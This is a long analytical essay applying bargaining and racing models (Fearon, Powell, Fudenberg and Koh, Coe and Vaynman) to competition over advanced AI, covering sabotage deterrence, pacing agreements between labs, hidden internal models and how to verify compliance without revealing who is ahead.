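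Even if a decisive lead in AI can't be shared, rivals may still be able to bargain over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that two sides fighting over something indivisible could instead draw lots for it, with each side's chance of winning the same as in the war, and avoid the losses from fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

### When the sides disagree about strength

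If each state in Fearon's example is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this must come from private information.

Uncertainty can cause a war even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose one state makes a single offer to a rival that is equally likely to be strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. War still costs each side $20, so a strong rival will accept no less than $55 and a weak one no less than $5. Offering $55 guarantees peace and leaves the first state $45. Offering $5 leaves it $50 on average, because it keeps $95 if the rival is weak and accepts, and expects $5 from fighting if the rival is strong. It therefore offers $5, and they fight half the time. If it knew the rival's strength, it would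 offer the least that rival would accept, avoid war and average $70, and the rival would do as well as before.

The rival can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak rival that passed for a strong one would get $55 instead of $5. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side generally makes the same demand whatever it hears. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States can back their words with costly steps such as mobilising troops, but those steps can raise the risk of war.

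States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling Russia this might have won concessions, but Russian leaders had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

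A government with advanced AI has the same mixed motives. It might exaggerate its systems to win concessions, or conceal them to avoid alarming rivals. An outsider whom both sides trust could help by measuring what each side's systems can do. The outsider would have to report how strong a system is without revealing how it works, a problem that inspectors of an AI agreement would face too. For example, learning that a rival's AI can break into its networks might persuade a state to negotiate. But if the report also listed the flaws the AI would use, the state could repair them, and the rival would lose its bargaining advantage.

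But learning more about a rival does not always bring peace. Britain had been unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more confident of the answer after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Days before war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Britain had learned that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Powell thinks models where private information is the only obstacle to a bargain misdescribe this case, because in them a fully informed state would rather satisfy its rival than fight, however much the rival demands.

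### When one side is about to become stronger

Powell attributes such cases to a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon had described how an expected shift in power creates this problem, and Powell showed that large, rapid shifts lie behind several kinds of war.

In a hypothetical example, A and B divide a prize of 1 every year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so all the prizes together are worth 10. Either side can start a war, and the winner then keeps every prize. War costs each side 1 in total. B has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B.

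Both sides know that A's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 next year. A could then get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, which leaves B at most 2. Even if A hands over all of this year's prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks now. Without the shift, A could get only 4 by fighting next year, and peace could give B up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

In Powell's general formula, the declining side can get at most 1 + δ(T − M) from peace, where δ is the discount factor (0.9), T is the value of all the prizes (10), and M is what the rising side could get by fighting next year.

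The war leaves each side with 4, although both would do better with a peaceful split of 5 each. The two sides share all their information, and neither is eager for war. A is willing to promise B half of every future prize, but B knows that A will demand more once it can. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". In the case of lost insurance between equals, by contrast, the likely winner no longer wants the deal at all.

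Now suppose nobody knows whether the shift will happen. If B thinks it will happen with probability s, peace can give B up to 6.4 − 3.6s, which is at least 4 if s is at most 2/3. When s is 1/2, peace can give B 4.6, so B accepts it. If a perfect forecast were published before B decides, half the time it would show that the shift is coming, and B would attack. The forecast therefore raises the chance of war from zero to one half and lowers the two sides' combined expected payoff from 10 to 9.

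| A's chance of winning | Most B can get from peace | B's value for fighting now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 6.4 | 4 | Peace |
| Equally likely to stay at 0.5 or jump to 0.9 | 4.6 | 4 | Peace |
| Jumps to 0.75 | 4.15 | 4 | Peace |
| Jumps to 0.9 | 2.8 | 4 | War |
| Rises to 0.9 in three equal yearly steps | 4.17 | 4 | Peace |

These figures assume that A offers the most generous terms it could credibly keep. In Fearon's version of the model, A instead demands as much as B will accept each year. B then keeps the peace only if it puts the chance of a shift at 1/6 or less. If B puts the chance at 1/2, it attacks when there is no forecast, and a forecast would prevent the war half the time. As in the Careful/Rush game, the danger of publishing depends on whether the frightened side is still holding back.

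In the last row of the table, A's strength grows over three years, so A can give B the whole prize each year, which is enough to make peace worthwhile for B. Delaying a sudden jump would not help, because B would attack just before it. A forecast of steady AI progress is therefore less dangerous to publish than a forecast of the same progress in one leap.

A rising side can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. In the example, limiting its chance to 0.75 would be enough. Fearon suggests that this is how to understand the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that had gained territory gave the others something to offset the gain.

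Deals are also harder to reach if whoever attacks first is more likely to win. In the $100 example, if the first attacker has a 60% chance of winning, it expects $40, so the only stable deals give each side between $40 and $60. Above 70%, no deal is stable, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, but it leaves fewer possible deals when something else goes wrong. A finding that AI gives cyberattackers a large advantage over defenders could have this effect.

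The shift in power from AI that worries states most is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Nobody knows whether AI can provide one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that very rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage. Convincing evidence for that view would calm a government considering an attack.

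News about a private company can affect these calculations too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, an AI company, as an extension of American state power. If a lab announces a breakthrough to impress investors, a foreign government may take it as a sign that the balance of power is about to change.

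### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

A state that fears a rival's AI project could attack the project instead of the country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want to turn this into a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state refrains from such a bid because it expects rivals to sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

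A perfect forecast started a war half the time in the earlier example, but it can prevent an attack when B can sabotage A at little loss to itself. Suppose B would lose 0.5 by permanently cancelling A's shift in power and 3.6 if the shift happened. B then prefers sabotage to waiting whenever it thinks the shift is more than about 14% likely. At even odds, B sabotages A if it has no forecast. A perfect forecast would spare A's project half the time, because B would learn that no shift is coming. This assumes that sabotage works and that A does not retaliate.

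Critics doubt both assumptions. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questions whether sabotage could stop a project, and argues that the red lines that would trigger it are unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy is a clear enough red line. Abecassis objects that such systems could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if this one proved too late.

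Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The objection is that a state that stops its project voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that defending against sabotage would use up resources the state needs for research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. This reply is a better argument for using sabotage to slow a rival than for using threats to deter one.

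In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state will get far enough ahead to justify such measures, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If governments come to share that view, evidence that AI is speeding up its own development will alarm them more than most news about who is ahead.

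Deterrence also requires each state to know what the others are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than the proposal's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. Accurate public information about where projects stand could prevent that mistake, but a state could also learn from it that its fears are justified and how long it has left to act.

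Even news about better security can cause alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects become very hard to hack, a state that wants to stop one may be left with only missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage can only delay AI development, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without large, vulnerable data centres.

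### Promising not to exploit a lead

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence, and that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest think they give up on assurances too early. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could.

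In their model, a leader may be restrained or aggressive, and a rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose exploiting the advantage is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and an early war would reduce the payoff of either type of leader by 3.

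An upfront sacrifice does not work as a signal of restraint. A restrained leader would give up as much as 3 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would give up as much as 13, because it would avoid the war and then exploit its advantage. So an aggressive leader would match any sacrifice a restrained one would make. The same is true of ongoing sacrifices that the leader has to make whatever it does later.

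A penalty that applies only if the leader exploits its advantage can make its promise not to do so believable. If the penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. The penalty must still outweigh the temptation once the leader has become far more powerful.

Most ordinary penalties fail that test. A state that breaks a public promise normally loses the trust of other countries and perhaps of its own voters. But a state that dominates the world may not need other countries' trust, and its voters may not punish it for winning. Patell and Guest therefore consider placing assets where the leader would lose them if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them. However,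 losing assets worth a fortune today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. It might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

The most complete way to reassure rivals would be to make exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest note that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that rivals would also need to know that there are no secret unrestricted systems.

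Intentions can also change, because governments change and power may alter the people who hold it. If war would reduce the rival's payoff by 3 and losing its sovereignty would reduce it by 30, the rival will attack if it thinks a currently restrained leader has more than a 10% chance of turning aggressive. Patell and Guest suggest that changing intentions undermine penalties too, but in their model, a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader would also stop one that became aggressive later.

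Partial reassurance may be enough, because rivals are unlikely to be certain of the worst. In the power-shift example, suppose B would attack because it thinks A has a 90% chance of gaining a large advantage. If a signal persuades B that there is a one-in-three chance A would not exploit that advantage, B's estimate of the chance of a harmful shift falls to 60%. That is below the two-thirds limit, so peace becomes possible again. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weak measures, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over the use of force.

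Some of these signals also give rivals new information. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, or revised its policy on autonomous weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits of stricter oversight probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of an overwhelming advantage. A promise not to use a specific capability that nobody else knew about would be much stronger evidence, and could provoke the attack that the leader was trying to avoid.

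## Judge whether rivals could see each other stop

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also favoured a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the two as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

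In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. On 12 September, Amodei set out a plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In theory they could slow down at any time, but Huamani and Chan list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

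In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab would keep racing even if its rivals stopped. If it would stop when they did, it faces a coordination problem instead and needs a way to tell what they are doing. Public statements can't settle which problem the labs have, because a lab can easily say it would stop whether or not that is true.

### Why a visible stop limits the race

Fudenberg and Koh model the coordination problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both have stopped.

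Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If its rival stops when the two are level, a firm can raise its profits by some percentage a year by continuing alone, but it risks losing everything. It stops once the yearly risk is at least as high as the percentage gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race goes no further than this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop, gain nothing by continuing, and stop too. Each firm can therefore end the race for both, and prefers that to a longer race in which its rival also advances.

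The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, taking the unit of time as a year, the danger starts at 20% a year and doubles about every 21 months. A firm level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 80% a year by continuing. The danger reaches that rate after about three and a half years, and by then the chance that disaster has struck is 78%. If the firms could choose a common stopping date, they would weigh the danger against only the 30% a year by which profits grow when both advance, so they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. Visibility alone can't make them stop that early, because no equilibrium in this example ends before about 1.9 years.

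These results also assume that the danger ends when development does. If it persists, a firm that stops still faces the existing danger and avoids only the increase. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm then continues only if its percentage gain in profit exceeds the increase in yearly danger divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing yearly danger. Suppose another year of development would raise profits by 8% and permanently add 2 percentage points to the yearly danger, and the discount rate is 10%. If the existing danger is 10% a year, the threshold is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, so the firm stops. If the existing danger is 30%, the threshold is 0.02/0.40, or 5%, so it continues. A finding that today's systems are more dangerous than anyone thought could therefore prolong the race, because the firms would have less expected future profit to lose.

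### A delay before the rival notices

The detection lag is the time between a rival changing its behaviour and others discovering the change. During this lag, a firm that stops first falls behind its rival and earns less profit, while the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example starts when each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other does too. While either firm is still developing, disaster arrives at a rate of λ = 1 a year, a 63% chance within a year. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5 a year, its rival's lowers them at β = 0.25, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, compared with about 1.2 years for racing until disaster strikes and 0.7 for stopping while the rival never does.

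If the average lag is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 15 years here, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium. If the lag is shorter, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer that the other stop first, so both may delay for a while. But a firm that delays gains only the extra profit it earns between its rival stopping and its finding out, and with a short lag that is too little to justify a long wait.

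With a limit of 15 years, slow detection seems to be a minor obstacle when the danger is this severe. However, the calculation assumes that each firm is certain its rival would stop once it learned that the firm had stopped.

### Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop

Developers have reason to doubt that some of their rivals would slow down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each lab should make its own technology safe, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that market forces were enough. Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement two months earlier, so even a single company can send mixed signals. Amodei doubted that China would slow down, and warned that American firms could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

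Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt by supposing that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A sane rival that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Let trust be the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop.
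- With intermediate trust, willing firms may both stop at once, but they may also both race for ever, because neither will go first.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to hold out, which limits the chance that two willing firms race for ever.

The boundaries between the zones depend on the detection lag. The table lists these boundaries, calculated from the paper's formulas and the numbers above. The last column shows what happens when trust is 8.3%.

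| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% | Both stop at once, or both race |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both race |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | One can stop first, and a willing rival follows |
| None | Impossible | 4.7% | One can stop first, and a willing rival follows |

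Faster detection makes it harder for two firms to stop together because each loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. Suppose both plan to stop today, but one considers continuing until it has that confirmation. If the other is willing to stop, waiting leaves the firm 5.4 worse off when the average lag is three years and 3.1 worse off when it is one year, because disaster may strike in the meantime. If the other will never stop, waiting leaves the firm 0.44 better off because it avoids standing still while its rival advances.

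At 8.3% trust, the expected gain from waiting is 0.40. With a three-year lag, the expected loss from waiting is 0.44, so the firm stops as planned. With a one-year lag, the expected loss falls to 0.26, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops.

Even faster detection makes early stopping possible again, but for a different reason. A firm that stops first now waits only briefly for a willing rival to follow. With a six-month lag, stopping first is worth 6.3 if the rival is willing and 0.7 if it is not. At 8.3% trust, that averages 1.20, slightly more than the 1.18 from racing. Under Fudenberg and Koh's bound, the chance that two willing firms race forever could still be as high as 90%. At 25% trust, it is at most 7%.

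The trust thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. If λ were 0.2, α 0.15 and β 0.1, a firm would need 28% trust to stop first with a one-year lag, and 20% even with instant detection.

A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore backfire when trust is weak, whereas higher trust never moves the firms into a worse zone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. But employees' signatures are weaker evidence of what a company will do than a commitment from its leaders.

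### When firms can pause and resume

A real lab that stops training models can start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities exceed what current safety knowledge can handle. Once a firm passes this threshold, there is some danger, which stays the same or grows as the gap widens and persists during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

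Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's profits rise when it develops at full speed, β is the rate at which its rival's full-speed development lowers them, and r is the discount rate. If both pace themselves to match safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger. Measured in years of current profit, this is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, their profits grow at α − β but they face a rising danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as an effective hazard, the constant yearly danger that would make racing equally valuable. Writing λ for it, racing is worth

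1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, pacing means giving up half of their 10% yearly growth in profits, which is worthwhile if racing would expose them to a danger of at least 5% a year.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same 5%, but racing remains one until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the growth from its own technology and gets no slowdown from the rival in return.

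| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

A study that raised both firms' estimate of the danger from 3% to 10% would therefore make pacing possible but not guarantee it, because each firm would also need to expect the other to pace. The firms could support that expectation with a standing threat, in which each paces as long as the other does but races for ever if it sees the other speed up.

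Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could increase danger by leading competitors to deploy risky technology they had been holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress instead lets cautious firms move faster without taking any risk.

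Pacing can also start too late. If the firms are already past the threshold, they have to stop and accept the danger until safety catches up. Suppose the danger is a constant 10% a year and the discount rate is 15%, with the other numbers unchanged. Two level firms will wait if safety needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up, and will otherwise keep racing. A report that safety research is two years behind could therefore support a pause, while a report that it is five years behind could convince both firms that a pause isn't worthwhile.

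### Models that rivals cannot see

The threat to resume racing works only if the firms can see each other speed up. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out, it can never close the firm's lead, because both now race at the same speed.

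With the same numbers (g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a 15% discount rate), the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained depends heavily on the danger.

| Constant yearly danger beyond the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 2.4 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the danger is severe enough, a firm would rather pace even if it could cheat unnoticed for years. But if firms notice cheating only after a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at any level of danger, in the weaker sense that neither firm would gain by changing its whole plan in advance.

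Leading labs have models that their rivals can't see. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated that between late February and late September 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on an index of capabilities. Brinton's data came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Evidence that would show rivals how fast a lab is moving may also help them catch up.

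Brinton argues that this gap intensifies the race, and would restrict labs to publicly released models in their own research. Patel (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, which would require a lab to release a new model to the public at least 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei had already suggested a waiting period before such use, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

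Fudenberg and Koh's model supports shortening the lag, but it treats hidden systems as harmless until a firm deploys them. It leaves out the danger of using a system inside the lab and the possibility that release makes things worse. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Patel's rule would prevent a lab that kept such a model private from using it to build a successor, which would slow the lab down even without a release.

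A lab can also publish measurements without releasing the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI and then Anthropic also published records of how well successive models predict text before later training.

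### Seeing what a rival does and seeing where it stands

These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' and Emery-Xu and colleagues' models, in which publishing capabilities causes harm. In those models, labs learn how close their rival is and choose their precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab learns whether its rival is still holding back and can change its own speed in response.

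Being able to respond to a rival matters even without a shared disaster. In the Careful/Rush game, two labs that know the prize is near both rush and get 1 each. Suppose they play the near version repeatedly, perhaps once for each generation of models, and each sees the other's choice after every round. Both start out careful, and each rushes for good once it has seen the other rush. A lab that rushes first gets 6 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Staying careful is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 40%. If a lab takes an extra round to notice that its rival has rushed, the chance must be at least 63%.

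A timeline forecast can weaken this kind of restraint even if every lab watches the others closely. If the forecast shows that the next generation of models will probably decide the race, the labs expect few later chances to punish a rival that rushes.

It also matters who would suffer from a disaster. Everyone in the race loses from one in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's, so a shared danger does not by itself make information helpful. But visibility does little to encourage pacing if a disaster would mainly hurt outsiders. Suppose a race carries a 10% yearly danger of disaster, but only one disaster in three would end the labs' own profits. If the labs care only about profits, they treat the danger as about 3.3%, which is below the 5% needed for pacing in the example, so they could keep racing even if they saw each other perfectly.

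A series of capability scores shows rivals whether a lab has slowed down, which can support restraint. But the latest score also shows them how far behind they are, which may undermine it. Someone deciding whether to publish a measurement of a lab's progress often can't separate these effects.

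## Verify an agreement without revealing who is ahead

Like capability scores, other proof of restraint can reveal too much. An arms inspector who enters a factory to look for banned missiles also sees the permitted ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit weapons, even when a limit would save both sides money.

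### How much inspection a deal can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret, and state A could respond by attacking or building up its own arms. A deal can hold only if monitoring reveals enough to A that cheating would leave B worse off, but not so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

These numbers are illustrative. As in the earlier power-shift example, A and B divide a prize of 1 every year, and all the prizes together are worth 10. Arming costs B 0.1 a year and has a 20% chance of success each year. Once armed, B could get 9 by fighting. Without a deal, A attacks at once, which leaves A with 4.5 and B with 4 and wastes the other 1.5. A can therefore offer B up to that 1.5 for complying.

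If B cheats for a year, its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.8. But B loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt. If A detects failed attempts with probability t, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) × 1.5, which exceeds the gain when t is above about 49%.

A could also break the deal by taking the whole prize this year and attacking next year, using what its inspectors had seen. If that attack would be worth W, the plan is worth 1 + 0.9W to A. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 4.4 to B. The deal must give each side at least what it could get by breaking it, and they have only 10 to share, so W can be at most about 5.1.

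| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | A's value for attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 4.5 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 4.8 | Deal holds |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 95% | 5.5 | No deal, because A would attack |

The table assumes that inspections lower B's value by as much as they raise A's value for attacking. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would support a deal, however tempted B was to cheat. In their account, fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states arm, because giving inspectors access would remove that fear. States refuse access because of what else it would reveal.

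The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty first failed and later succeeded on this point. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

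In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. The United States knew that some violations could escape this system, but thought it would catch enough. It also helped the treaty that Soviet leaders had concluded their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

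### What different checks give away

An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would be a yes-or-no report on whether a lab is within an agreed limit. Suppose a lab scores 70 on some test and thinks its rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Learning that the rival is below a limit of 80 raises the chance that the two are within 10 points of each other from 20% to 25%. Publishing the rival's score would tell the lab exactly how close they are.

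A series of limits would reveal more than a single one. With a limit every 5 points and an announcement whenever a lab reached one, rivals would always know each other's scores to within 5 points. Even with a single limit, the first lab to stop would reveal that it was ahead. A joint report covering all the labs together, issued on fixed dates, would hide which was closest to the limit. Such reports need no new technology, but in 2026 the labs had not agreed on what to measure or who should judge it.

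Monitoring chips avoids some of the difficulty, because large data centres are hard to hide. The naval treaties signed between the world wars needed no inspections for the same reason. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Governments never agreed on limits for land and air forces. They could not tell where civilian aircraft production ended and military production began.

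Data centres are easy to see from the outside, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. To tell training from serving customers, a monitor would need records from inside the data centre. Those records would reveal how a lab divides its computing, which labs treat as a commercial secret.

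Counting chips also misses progress that comes from using them better, so a lab could keep to a chip limit and still advance quickly. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments' AI rules assume that advances come from ever larger training runs, although companies were already turning to other methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing.

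Cryptography could in principle prove compliance without a trusted inspector. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lab could publish a digital fingerprint of its training records, which would expose any later changes to them. It could then prove that the computing described in those records stayed below the limit. But proving a calculation this way takes far more computing than doing it, so the method is impractical for a full frontier training run.

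Rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the training would take less computing power. If a lab had falsified 5% of the pieces, rerunning 60 of them would expose it about 95% of the time. The inspector would see some of the lab's methods unless the reruns took place on a sealed machine that both sides trusted. Neither technique can rule out a secret training run on undeclared chips, so somebody would still have to keep track of the chips.

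Most of this work is still at the planning stage for agreements between states. A 2026 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification.

### Evaluators inside the labs

A third party could see everything and report only whether a lab had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trusted the monitor. After the Gulf War, Iraq had reason to distrust its inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons,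 although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A lab or government that turns inspectors away may likewise have reasons other than hiding a violation.

Amodei's September 2026 plan begins with monitors of this kind. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The later steps require agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then between democratic and authoritarian governments.

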